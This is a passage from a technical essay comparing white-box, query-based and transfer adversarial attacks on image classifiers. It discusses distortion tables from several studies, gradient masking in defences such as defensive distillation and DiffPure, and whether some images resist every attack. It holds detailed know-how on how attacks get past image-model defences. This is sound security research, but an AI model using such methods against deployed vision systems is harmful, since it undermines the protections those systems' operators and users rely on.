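| AlexNet | 56.8% | 0.19 | 2.17 | 11 |
| VGG16 | 74.9% | 0.09 | 2.44 | 27 |
| Dual Path Network 68b | 83.8% | 0.08 | 3.82 | 48 |
| RegNetY 032 | 85.8% | 0.11 | 4.94 | 45 |
| EfficientNet | 82.8% | 0.17 | 3.56 | 21 |
| EfficientNet NoisyStudent | 82.7% | 0.19 | 2.37 | 12 |
| EfficientNet AdvProp | 84.3% | 0.31 | 4.35 | 14 |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision library) | 77.9% | 0.10 | 2.77 | 28 |
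| ResNet-50 (timm library) | 80.5% | 0.15 | 4.35 | 29 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 60.8% | 2.56 | 9.88 | 4 |

Maho and colleagues report an average ratio of 20 between the two half-distortions, but the plain average of the ratios for the 16 models is 26. The individual ratios range from about 4 to 48. They also report a ratio of 10 for AdvProp, an EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial examples, although its half-distortions give 14. These discrepancies are small compared with the differences between models.

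The way a model was trained matters as much as its architecture. The two ordinary ResNet-50s differ only in their training, but the timm version needs about 1.5 times as much distortion as the other under both attacks. NoisyStudent, which was trained partly on another network's labels, is slightly harder to fool than the plain EfficientNet with the white-box attack but a third easier with the black-box one.

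Adversarial training changes the gap most. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a white-box half-distortion 26 times that of the torchvision ResNet-50, but its black-box half-distortion is only 3.6 times as large. A developer who tested only with SurFree would greatly underestimate the benefit.

### Do the two kinds of robustness conflict?

Among models without adversarial training, Maho and colleagues' published numbers show that robustness to white-box attacks is a poor guide to robustness to black-box attacks, and vice versa. They say that their plot of black-box against white-box half-distortion shows a negative correlation, with exceptions such as VGG16, which is weak under both attacks, and AdvProp, which is strong under both. Their numbers hardly support this. Over the 14 models without adversarial training, the correlation is about −0.2, which could easily arise by chance with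 so few models. Without AlexNet and NoisyStudent, it is about +0.3. Over all 16 models, it is about +0.9, but nearly all of that comes from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is far above the rest on both measures.

The paper also interprets white-box and black-box robustness in two opposite ways. Its discussion of results treats white-box robustness as a measure of how close natural images are to the boundary, and black-box robustness as a measure of how complex the boundary is. Its conclusion says that black-box robustness indicates the distance and white-box robustness the curvature. The first interpretation makes more sense, because a good white-box attack directly estimates the distance to the nearest boundary.

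Even so, the black-box half-distortion depends on the boundary's distance as well as its shape. If every boundary moved twice as far away without changing shape, both half-distortions would roughly double, but their ratio would stay about the same. The ratio is therefore the better indicator of how hard the boundary makes the search.

### What the ratio implies about direction

The 1/cos θ rule for flat boundaries helps interpret the gap. On an ImageNet photograph, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the shortest perturbation is typically about 1/388. If the minimum distortion is 0.10, a random direction that points towards the boundary would need a distortion of about 39 to reach it.

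A factor of 20 corresponds to a cosine of 1/20, or an angle of 87 degrees. The perturbation that a query-based attack finds is therefore almost perpendicular to the best one, and only 1/400 of its squared length lies in the useful direction. But it is 19 times better aligned than random noise, and in high dimensions this small alignment is enough to reduce the distortion from about 39 to 2.

The same calculation gives a cosine of 1/51 for the decision-based attacks on CoaT-Lite, and about 1/4 for SurFree on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The result may be much better on the robust model because that model's shortest perturbations are smoother. Zhao and colleagues show that perturbations computed on an adversarially trained source model follow the shapes in the photograph, while those from DI on an ordinary source model look like noise. SurFree searches for low-frequency patterns, so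 it may find the first kind more easily.

According to the cosine formulas for random probes, an attacker needs about 380 exact slope measurements to reach a cosine of 1/20 on an ImageNet photograph, or about 590 if the attacker learns only the sign of each slope. SurFree had 5,000 queries in RoBIC, but it used them to test random turns rather than to estimate the normal. If an attacker could use all 5,000 queries to measure slope signs at one point on a flat boundary, the cosine would be about 0.15 and the perturbation about seven times the minimum length. Part of the factor of 20 therefore comes from the search method, and a better method could reduce it without extra queries.

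### More queries close most of the gap

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) ran the Boundary Attack on 250 ImageNet photographs until it converged, with almost no limit on queries, and compared it with gradient-based attacks. The table converts their median squared errors into distortions.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (white-box) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
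| Carlini–Wagner (white-box) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Boundary Attack (labels only) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

On the ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found perturbations within about 15% of the size of DeepFool's. It took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, or eight for every pixel value, compared with about 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool. Labels therefore contain enough information to find a small perturbation, and the factor of 20 arises when attacks are limited to a few thousand queries.

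Small images make this easier to see because they have fewer directions to search. Dong and colleagues allowed score-based attacks up to 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, or 6.5 for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The table gives the smallest median L∞ distance that any attack of each kind achieved, on a scale of 0 to 1. PGD-AT and TRADES are adversarially trained.

| Model | White-box | Score-based | Transfer |
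|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, undefended | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| PGD-AT | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| TRADES | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| RSE, randomised | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

The best score-based attack here was NATTACK, which learns a distribution of perturbations likely to cause an error. It matched the white-box attacks on the first three models. The transfer attacks needed about 25 times as much distortion as the white-box attacks on the undefended model, but less than twice as much on the adversarially trained models. Dong and colleagues used TRADES as the source model for every other target and PGD-AT as the source for TRADES, so the source was well matched to the robust targets but not to the undefended model.

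The gap between white-box and query-based attacks widens again when the model is randomized. Against RSE, the white-box distance was 0.018, and NATTACK needed 0.031. NES and SPSA, which estimate gradients from random probes, needed 0.293 and 0.208, more than ten times the white-box distance.

The newest ImageNet figures come from studies that each concentrate on one kind of attack: Scionis and colleagues on white-box attacks, the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues on transfer attacks, and Ma and colleagues on query-based attacks. A comparison therefore has to use results from different networks and can only be rough. With 10,000 queries on Inception-v4, Ma and colleagues reached a mean distortion of 4.3 with Sign-OPT and 1.5 with Prior-OPT, which also used two source models. Rony and colleagues tested the white-box attack DDN on the related Inception v3 and found a mean distortion of 0.18.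 These figures suggest that attacks need about 24 times the white-box distortion with queries alone, and about 8 times with queries guided by source models. Because the networks and photographs differ, either ratio could be well off.

### Where the flat boundary misleads

RoBIC measured distances, not angles, so the cosine of 1/20 is only an effective value. A curved boundary can produce the same ratio of distances from quite different directions.

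Suppose that the boundary curves around the image, so that the correct class fills a ball of radius R, and that the nearest point of its surface is at a distance r. A perturbation at a right angle to the shortest one would never reach a flat boundary. It leaves the ball after a distance of

√(2Rr − r²).

If R is 200 times r, this is 20r. So even a perturbation with a cosine of exactly zero can give a factor of 20 if the boundary curves gently.

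If the boundary curves the other way, the errors could fill a ball of the same size. Seen from the image, that ball occupies a cone, and any direction with a cosine below about 0.1 misses it. An attacker with a cosine of 1/20 would then never cross the boundary, although a perturbation of 20 times the minimum would be enough to cross a flat boundary.

Brendel and colleagues observed that the boundary typically becomes flatter as their attack gets closer to the original image, so the linear formula is probably more reliable for white-box distortions around 0.1 than for black-box distortions of 3 or 10.

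The number of classes also affects the ratio. When there are many, as with ImageNet's 1,000, a perturbation aimed badly at the nearest class may cross into another class first, which makes it shorter than the formula predicts.

Clipping to the valid pixel range also shortens large perturbations and changes their direction, because a value already at 0 or 255 can move only one way. This affects very few values in a photograph at a distortion of 0.1, but it could affect many at 39, the distortion that the formula predicts for random noise. Handwritten digits are an extreme case because nearly all their pixels are black or white. Clipped noise mostly brightens their background and darkens their strokes, so it is no longer random in the sense that the formula assumes.

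The formula is inaccurate for such digits. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports that Gaussian noise fooled an ordinary digit classifier at a median distortion of 47, compared with 10 for the best attacks. With 784 pixel values, a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/28, so the formula predicts that noise needs about 28 times the minimum distortion, but it needed only about five times as much. Curvature, clipping and the other classes could all have contributed to the difference.

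RoBIC's rounding affects small distortions. At a distortion of 0.10, at most 1% of the values in a rounded image can differ from the original, so the white-box perturbation can't follow the gradient exactly. A ratio based on white-box distances measured without rounding the images would probably be larger.

### When the attacker with less access wins

A white-box attacker can also query the model and use a source model, so the best white-box attack should never need more distortion than the best black-box attack. When a study reports the opposite, its white-box attack has failed to find the smaller perturbations that the black-box attack found.

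A white-box attack can miss smaller perturbations simply because it doesn't search enough. The Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner on all three ImageNet networks in the earlier table. The networks were undefended, and DeepFool's results show that their gradients were usable. Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with its default settings, and more searching would probably have found smaller perturbations.

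Gradient masking, a more serious cause, makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary farther from the inputs. The model then looks robust under gradient attacks but is about as fragile as before. A developer may mask gradients deliberately, for example by adding a step that has no gradient, or by accident during training.

Defensive distillation is the classic example. It divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then uses the second network with T = 1.

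Suppose there are two classes and T = 100. To give the correct class a probability of 99% during training, the network needs a logit lead of 100 × ln 99, or about 460. When T drops to 1, the same lead gives the wrong class a probability of e⁻⁴⁶⁰, around 10⁻²⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability, so it also becomes zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Lowering T does not change the predicted label for any image, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is largest.

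According to Brendel and colleagues, distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the rate recovered to almost 100% once attackers used the logits instead of the probabilities. The Boundary Attack needs neither logits nor probabilities. Its median distortion was 16.5 on a distilled digit classifier, compared with 15.3 on the standard version, and 0.92 on a distilled CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.60. Distillation may have made the CIFAR-10 network a little more robust, but by far less than one would infer from the failed gradient attacks.

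### A reversal on handwritten digits

Schott and colleagues found a less obvious case in a widely respected defence, a digit classifier trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, which they also attacked under L2. The table gives median distortions, converted from their L2 norms, for this network and an ordinary one. BIM is an iterative gradient attack much like PGD. "Estimated gradients" are those the attacker calculated from the model's scores.

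| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, exact gradients | 10 | 44 |
| BIM, estimated gradients | 10 | 31 |
| DeepFool, exact gradients | 11 | 82 |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 12 | 46 |
| Transfer | 10 | 34 |
| Boundary Attack | 11 | 13 |

On the ordinary network, all three kinds of attack find minimum perturbations of similar size, without the gap of 20 or more that appears on photographs. Each image has only 784 pixel values, so a black-box attacker can search thoroughly.

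On the adversarially trained network, the order is reversed. The Boundary Attack needed less than a third of BIM's distortion, and even the transfer attack did better than BIM. Estimated gradients also worked better than exact ones. This is a typical symptom of masking, because an estimate measures the change over a small step and can pick up a difference where the exact gradient is almost zero. (The attacks with estimated gradients also had the advantage of several step sizes.)

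The reversal changes how effective the defence appears. Compared with the ordinary network, adversarial training more than quadrupled the L2 distance found by BIM but hardly increased the distance found by the Boundary Attack. The original evaluation had reported a median L2 norm above 5, a distortion of more than 46, and Schott and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of the Boundary Attack from that evaluation. The network remained robust under L∞, the norm it was trained for. The best white-box attack needed a median perturbation of 0.34 and transfer attacks needed 0.39, in keeping with the normal order, in which white-box attacks need the smaller perturbation.

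A step without a useful gradient need not hide a model's weakness if the attacker adapts. Schott and colleagues also tested a network that turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the digit. The true gradient of that step is zero almost everywhere, so the white-box attacks replaced it with an approximation that ignores the thresholding. BIM then needed a median distortion of 9, while the decision-based Boundary Attack needed 30 and, used alone, would have made the model look more robust than it was.

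Schott and colleagues also designed a classifier, ABS, that learns to generate digits of each class and picks the class that best explains the image. It finds that explanation by a search, so an attacker has no simple gradient to follow. They wrote an attack specifically for ABS, with full knowledge of how it works, but its median distortion was 25, slightly more than the 22 that DeepFool reached with estimated gradients. Full access therefore does not guarantee the best attack. They acknowledge that the lack of gradients might give their model an unfair advantage.

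### Smaller reversals and the case of DiffPure

Two CIFAR-10 defences tested by Dong and colleagues show the same pattern. One of them, ADP, trains several networks together and encourages them to make different mistakes. Its median L∞ distance was 0.008 under the best white-box attack and 0.005 under NATTACK. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 12.2% under the white-box attack and 2.4% under NATTACK.

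The other defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. The white-box attacks used an approximate gradient for the compression and reached a median of 0.007. NATTACK reached 0.000 to three decimal places, which is less than an eighth of a pixel step. This may be because the software rounds values down to whole numbers before compressing them. A tiny decrease could then lower a value by a full step, which a smooth approximation of the gradient would not reveal. If so, NATTACK's smaller median is partly due to how the software handles fractions, and an attacker who has to submit images with whole-number pixel values could not exploit this.

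DiffPure, a more recent and more disputed example, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before an ordinary classifier sees the image. Its developers reported high white-box robustness. Zhao and colleagues then tried 23 transfer attacks with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Most had little effect, and a basic PGD attack succeeded on 13.1% of images, not much more than the 8.3% that the defended model misclassified without an attack. But RFA, which uses an adversarially trained source model, succeeded on 69.4%, and CDA, which trains a network to produce perturbations, succeeded on 62.0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DiffPure gives "a false sense of security".

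Their evidence for a reversal is weaker than Schott's. They compared the transfer results with the robustness that DiffPure's developers had claimed, rather than with their own white-box attack at the same budget. The budget of 16/255 is also large. In the same experiment, RFA succeeded on 62.0% of images against an adversarially trained model, almost as often as against DiffPure, so its success is weak evidence of a flaw specific to DiffPure. CDA provides stronger evidence because it succeeded on only 26.0% of images against the adversarially trained model. The results show that DiffPure fails to remove some large, structured perturbations. A stronger white-box attack would be needed to test whether DiffPure's gradients also kept attacks from finding smaller ones.

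### What the normal order can prove

Researchers often use the order of the attacks as a test for masking. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested classifiers that, like ABS, model what images of each class look like. On digits, white-box PGD needed a mean L∞ distance of 0.21 to 0.30, depending on the version of the classifier. Transfer attacks needed 0.36 to 0.38 when the attacker trained a substitute on the classifier's probabilities and training data, and 0.38 to 0.43 when the attacker could only query its labels. The score-based attack SPSA was also weaker than PGD. At a budget of 0.3, it left the classifiers with 56% to 79% accuracy, compared with 2% to 30% under PGD. The white-box attack was also the strongest on pictures of aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10.

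Li and colleagues conclude that masking is unlikely to explain their models' robustness. The exact mean distances deserve little weight, since they tried only five budgets and counted a failed attack on digits as a distance of 0.6. But the order of the attacks is consistent across models and datasets, which rules out the kind of gross failure that Schott and colleagues found.

The black-box attacks in this test may have been too weak to expose anything subtler. The substitutes were ordinary convolutional networks. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred fairly well between generative classifiers, but not between generative and ordinary ones, so a generative substitute would have been a harder test. Their classifiers also draw random samples to make each prediction, and this noise can distort SPSA's gradient estimates, as it did on RSE.

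In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) applied the same test to networks that sample images unevenly, as the retina does. PGD did better than both the Boundary Attack and a transfer attack from a standard ResNet. In two further checks, PGD reduced accuracy to zero when the budget was large enough and was at least as strong as a single-step attack. A model with badly masked gradients would probably fail at least one of these checks.

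The test's sensitivity depends on how large the gap between the attacks would be on a model without masking. On the torchvision ResNet-50, BP needed a distortion of 0.10 and SurFree 2.77. If masking had made BP ten times worse, it would have needed 1.0, still well below SurFree's distortion. With a few thousand queries on large photographs, SurFree would beat BP only if masking made BP drastically worse. The test is much more sensitive on small images, or with several queries for every pixel value, because a black-box attack should then come close to the white-box result.

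## Whether some inputs resist all attacks

Masked gradients can make an attack fail on a whole model even though small adversarial perturbations exist. The same can happen on a single image, so when an attack fails, the image may be far from the decision boundary or the attack may have missed a small perturbation that works. When researchers call such images "robust", the strength of their claims varies widely.

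For any useful classifier, a large enough perturbation can change the label of any image. Suppose a classifier gives image x one label and image x′ another. Every point (1 − t)x + tx′ on the line between them is a valid image, because each pixel value stays between its values in x and x′. The label must change somewhere on this line, so a large enough step from x towards x′ always works. The point where it changes lies within half the line's length of at least one of the two images, so that image has a minimum perturbation of no more than half the distance between them. The closest CIFAR-10 pair from different classes that Risse and colleagues found is 0.27 apart in L∞, so any classifier that labels both images correctly has a minimum perturbation of 0.135 or less, about 34 pixel steps, on at least one of them.

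An image can resist every attack up to a given distortion, and a certified radius proves this for one image, one model and one norm. Without a proof, an experiment can show only that the image resisted the attacks tried within that limit. Adding another attack can reduce the number of resistant images but never increase it. The share of images that resist every attack tried is the height of the attack frontier at that distortion.

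The claim that some images need a larger perturbation than most is much weaker, and almost certain to be true. Most research on the "attackability" of images is about ranking them by the size of the perturbation they need.

### How much the failures overlap

The number of images that resist every attack depends on each attack's failure rate and on how much the failures overlap. Suppose that each of three attacks fails on 20% of images. If they fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the images survive all three. If they fail on the same images, 20% survive, because the second and third attacks succeed only on images that the first had already broken.

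Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, measured how far the images that are hard for one attack are also hard for others. For each image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), they found the smallest perturbation that worked with the single-step attack FGSM, then ranked the images by the size of that perturbation. They did the same with PGD, BIM, Carlini–Wagner, L-BFGS (the method Szegedy and colleagues used) and JSMA, which changes only a few pixels. A rank correlation of 1 means that two attacks put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. On three networks, the correlations with the FGSM ranking ranged from about 0.82 to 0.95.

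With these correlations, the three-attack example is much closer to the case where the attacks all fail on the same images than to the case where they fail independently. If an image's difficulties under different attacks depend on each other as jointly normal variables do, about 11% of images resist all three attacks when the rank correlation between every pair of attacks is 0.82, and about 15% do when it is 0.95.

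High agreement doesn't prove that the images are far from the boundary. All six attacks are white-box and follow gradients of the same network, so a misleading gradient near one image could make all of them fail. Raina and Gales also compared each attack only with FGSM, and they included no query-based or transfer attack.

For transfer attacks, the evidence comes from the 48-model study, in which Maho and colleagues compared DI, TAIG and DWP on 100 photographs. When one attack needed a large distortion for a given image, source and target, the others usually did too. Some of this agreement must come from the models, because a robust target is hard for every attack on every photograph. Pooling all the source-target pairs would therefore produce a correlation even if the photographs were equally difficult. Comparing the attacks separately for each pair would isolate the image's contribution.

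### A study of forty attacks

Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, used a wider range of attacks. They took 500 CIFAR-10 images and ran 40 variants of 17 attacks, which included blurring, noise, lower contrast and inverted colours as well as gradient methods. They computed perturbations on each of three small networks and tested them on all three. Some images hardly ever changed label, while every attack fooled every network on 23 others. Most images were sensitive to about 10 of the 40 variants.

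These results may not show that some images are resistant and others fragile, because simpler explanations also fit the numbers. The three networks classified only 67%, 76% and 86% of unaltered test images correctly, and Idika and Akturk do not describe removing the images that the networks got wrong. An unaltered image that all three misclassify would count as fooled by every attack, and 23 such images out of 500 would not be surprising.

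The typical count of 10 may also reflect the attacks more than the images. Idika and Akturk set the budget to 1.0 in every norm. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, an L∞ budget of 1.0 lets an attacker replace the whole picture, while an L1 budget of 1.0 is only enough to change one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1. Of the 11 variants they single out as strongest, 10 use L∞ and the other rotates, shifts or resizes the picture. The same ten or so attacks, the ones with an enormous budget, may have succeeded on most images.

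Weak attacks inflate the count of resistant images. Blurring an image or changing its contrast moves it in a direction that has little to do with the nearest decision boundary, so the failure of such an attack is not evidence that a well-aimed perturbation would also fail. The paper's examples are also inconsistent, because image 481 appears in both the list of very sensitive images and the list of insensitive ones.

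### Images that are hard for several models

Changing the model is a better test of whether difficulty belongs to the image. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) started with the 19,025 ImageNet validation images, 38% of the total, that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. They added random noise or changed the contrast, shifting no pixel value by more than 38 steps. This changed at least one classifier's answer on 9,615 images, which they called fragile. The other 9,410 were the hard images.

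The split predicted how often real attacks succeeded. PGD perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 51% of the fragile images and 15% of the hard ones. Hard images were more vulnerable when the source model was more similar to the target. Perturbations computed on one vision transformer fooled a smaller version of it on 81% of the fragile images and 53% of the hard ones.

For each image, Ozbulak and colleagues also counted how many of the 42 pairs of source and target models its perturbations transferred between, averaged over three attacks. The count was below 5 for 585 images and above 25 for 1,743. Images with higher counts tended to need smaller perturbations, with a correlation of −0.67 between count and L2 perturbation size.

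In one study's best-known result, transfer success between two models differed by up to 12.5 percentage points across 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each. Ordinary sampling error explains a spread of this size. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error for 1,000 images is 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 samples should lie about 12 points apart. Two samples picked at random would typically differ by only about 2 points. The choice of images matters far more when someone, deliberately or not, selects images that are easy or hard to attack.

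In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues looked for photographs that are hard to attack. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of ImageNet classes, and kept the 434,337 that three classifiers all labelled correctly. They then ran PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Only 15,554 of these photographs (3.6%) kept their correct label on all three models.

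The resistance partly carried over to models that were not used to select the photographs. Under PGD at the same budget, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MNASNet still classified 41% to 58% of these photographs correctly, but none of those in an ordinary comparison set. So something about the photographs makes them harder to attack, although PGD still succeeded on around half of them on these three networks.

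Both studies start with images that every model classifies correctly. Pestana and colleagues' 3.6% is therefore a share of easy photographs, and the share among all photographs would presumably be lower.

Resistance on every model at once is rarer still, and results from Raina and Gales put a ceiling on it. They tried to predict which CIFAR-10 images would resist PGD at a budget of 0.10 on all four of their networks. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are resistant with the share of resistant images that are flagged. Flagging every image scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of all images that are resistant. They report each predictor's best score over all thresholds, including the one that flags every image, so no reported score can be lower than 2p/(1 + p). Their weakest predictor scored 0.008, so p is at most about 0.4%, or roughly 40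 of the 10,000 test images. For one of the four networks alone, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 8%.

### Why the model matters more at small distortions

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer a reason why images that resist attack on one network are vulnerable on another. They distinguish perturbations that alter patterns which help predict the class across the whole dataset, though people don't notice them, from perturbations that exploit an accident of one training run, which they call an adversarial bug.

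One experiment used four more copies of a network, trained from different random starting points, to tell whether a perturbation altered a pattern the networks share or exploited a bug in the original. If a perturbation that fools the original also changes the copies' answers, it has probably altered a shared pattern. If the copies' answers hardly change, it has exploited a bug. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of small successful perturbations exploited bugs. At larger perturbation budgets, most relied on shared patterns.

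Perturbations that don't transfer are also brittle. Crawford and colleagues applied the random shifts, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training to perturbed images. The network went back to the original label 86% of the time for perturbations deliberately made not to transfer, but only 4.5% of the time for ordinary PGD perturbations.

An undefended classifier's minimum distortion is often a fraction of a pixel step. At that scale, bugs (accidents of a particular trained copy) should be common, so an image that resists attack on one copy may be easy to attack on another just because that copy has different bugs. At larger distortions, resistance should depend more on the image. But PGD uses its full distortion budget, so perturbations at larger budgets go further past the decision boundary and might transfer better for that reason alone.

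Adversarial training affects resistance much more than any image property these studies found. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that its best CIFAR-10 model classified 73.7% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Those images count as resistant for that model, attack and budget. A CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training has almost no resistant images at that distance.

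### What a stronger attack or a larger budget does

Most of the photographs that Pestana and colleagues selected resisted attack only at small perturbation budgets. ResNet-50's accuracy on a sample of them fell from 99.8% at a budget of 0.01 to 43.9% at 0.02 and 17.5% at 0.04 (about 10 pixel steps). If 17.5% of all the selected photographs resist attack at 0.04, they make up about 0.6% of the easy photographs the team started with.

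Other attacks in the same tests apparently had no effect. DDN left ResNet-50 at 100% accuracy after 20, 40 and 60 steps. Its radius grows by 5% after each failure, so an L2 norm that started at 1 would reach 18.7 after 60 steps. That is a distortion of about 12, more than was allowed for the PGD attack that fooled ResNet-50 on over four-fifths of the photographs. The constant 100% accuracy therefore looks like the result of a fault in the attack or its settings. DDN almost never failed in Rony and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

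The thresholds that Raina and Gales chose also depend on the attack. They call an image attackable if its smallest known perturbation is below one threshold and robust if it is above a higher one. They set these thresholds at 0.05 and 0.39 for FGSM, then lowered them to 0.03 and 0.10 for PGD, because PGD finds smaller perturbations. The threshold for a robust image thus fell by a factor of almost four, although the images and networks were the same. PGD ran for only eight iterations, so a longer search would probably lower the threshold further.

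If the perturbation of 0.39 is on the usual 0 to 1 scale, it equals 99 pixel steps, about twice the noise that makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. An image's resistance to FGSM at that size shows how inaccurate a single gradient step becomes far from the original image.

If the decision boundary is close to an input in many directions, it is less likely that every attack will miss the small adversarial perturbations that cross it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the nearest boundary point to each. They then repeated the search past 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The average distance rose only slowly. On an ordinary network, the perturbations were still hard to see after 50 directions, but on an adversarially trained one, they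 became noticeable at about the twentieth.

The boundary usually stayed close between these directions too. Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image and found the boundary at similar distances along most of them, though occasionally it was much further away. They excluded mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range. An attack that misses the nearest boundary point could therefore still find many others nearly as close, at least on ordinary networks. These results are averages over 100 images, so they don't rule out a rare image with only one weak direction.

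Some theorists have tried to use the number of dimensions to prove that no image can resist all attacks. On the surface of a sphere with thousands of dimensions, almost every point is very close to any region that covers half the surface. If images were spread out like this and a classifier's errors took up a reasonable share of the space, nearly every image would be close to an error. But *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that real images violate these assumptions because each class occupies a small, localised part of the space, so the impossibility results don't apply directly.

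Experiments still support this. In one of that study's comparisons, the distortion an untargeted attack needed fell from 6.6 to 1.7 as image resolution rose from 64 to 400 (assuming the study's errors are on a 0 to 1 scale), so an image that seems resistant at low resolution may not be at a higher one.

### Confidence and gradients as warning signs

If hard images share a recognisable property, an evaluator could spot them without running any attack. The model's confidence is not enough to identify them, because it reflects only the lead of the top logit, and the linear distance formula divides that lead by the length of the gradient. An image with a lead of 10 and a gradient of length 50 is 0.2 from the boundary, while one with a lead of 4 and a gradient of length 4 is 1.0 away.

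This explains why confidence is better at finding fragile images than resistant ones. A tiny lead nearly always means the boundary is near, but the boundary can also be near when the lead is large, if the logits change quickly. Raina and Gales saw this asymmetry on CIFAR-100. The target model's confidence identified images that were attackable on every network with an F1 score of 0.79, close to the 0.83 of a detector trained for the purpose. For images robust on every network under FGSM, confidence scored 0.03 and the trained detector 0.57.

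Ozbulak and colleagues tried the ratio of the second-highest predicted probability to the highest. Its correlation with the L2 perturbation that PGD needed was −0.64, and they too found it more reliable for fragile images. Pestana and colleagues found that the gap between the top two logits was larger for many non-robust photographs than for robust ones.

Liang and colleagues describe a measure called ZGP, the share of pixel values at which the gradient of the loss is close to zero. It captures the gradient term in the formula, which confidence leaves out. However, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss also shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so a near-zero gradient can mean either that the boundary is far away or only that the loss has flattened. Dividing the logit lead by the size of its gradient, as DeepFool does at each step, avoids this problem wherever the boundary is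 nearly flat.

### Object size and texture

Liang and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no model of the task at all. They noticed that images with small objects and weak textures seemed easier to attack, and in January 2026 they combined the two observations in a score called object texture intensity, or OTI. A general-purpose detector marks the main object in the picture, and a standard edge filter measures how sharply brightness changes at each point. The score is

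OTI = (sum of edge strengths inside the object) / (number of values in the whole image).

An object that covers 40% of the picture with an average edge strength of 0.2 scores 0.08. If it covered only 10%, it would score 0.02 and count as easier to attack.

To test the score, Liang and colleagues used it to rank the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then attacked the 10% with the lowest scores. The table shows how much higher the success rate was on these images than on randomly chosen ones, averaged over attacks and targets.

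| Transfer attack | L∞ budget | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one source | 10/255 | 13.4 points |
| Untargeted, several sources | 10/255 | 13.6 points |
| Targeted, one source | 16/255 | 6.8 points |
| One source, adversarially trained targets | not stated | 12.2 points |

In a further test on 1,000 images, the query-based attacks ADBA and TtBA both needed smaller perturbations for low-scoring images, a result shown only as a bar chart. Since the same score works for transfer and query-based attacks, some of the same images are probably hard for both.

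The gains are weaker evidence about resistant images than they appear. If the easiest tenth of images lies 13.4 points above the average, the other nine-tenths average only 1.5 points below it. Liang and colleagues also count every wrong label after an attack as a success, and describe no step that removes images the target would have misclassified anyway. They note that small, faint objects are already hard to recognise, so ordinary errors may account for part of the 13.4 points.

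The texture half of the score conflicts with what Pestana and colleagues found. They trained simple classifiers to separate robust photographs from others using 72 texture statistics, and the best was right 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its most useful statistic was dissimilarity, the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Photographs with lower dissimilarity were more likely to be robust. Yet Liang and colleagues also tested edge strength over the whole image, which measures nearly the same thing, and found that images with lower values were easier to attack.

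Both results might be right under their own conditions. Pestana and colleagues used white-box PGD at 2.5 pixel steps on photographs that three models already recognised, while Liang and colleagues used transfer attacks at 10 steps on all validation images. A smooth background might help a classifier keep its answer under a small perturbation, and faint texture on the object could leave less for a large perturbation to overcome. Until someone tests both measures on the same images with the same attacks, texture by itself is a poor guide. The evidence for object size is stronger, since it was generally the better of the OTI score's two components.

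A photograph contains useful information about how hard it is to attack. Pestana and colleagues retrained a ResNet-152 to make the same distinction from the photographs themselves, and it was right 88.6% of the time.

### When distance and effort disagree

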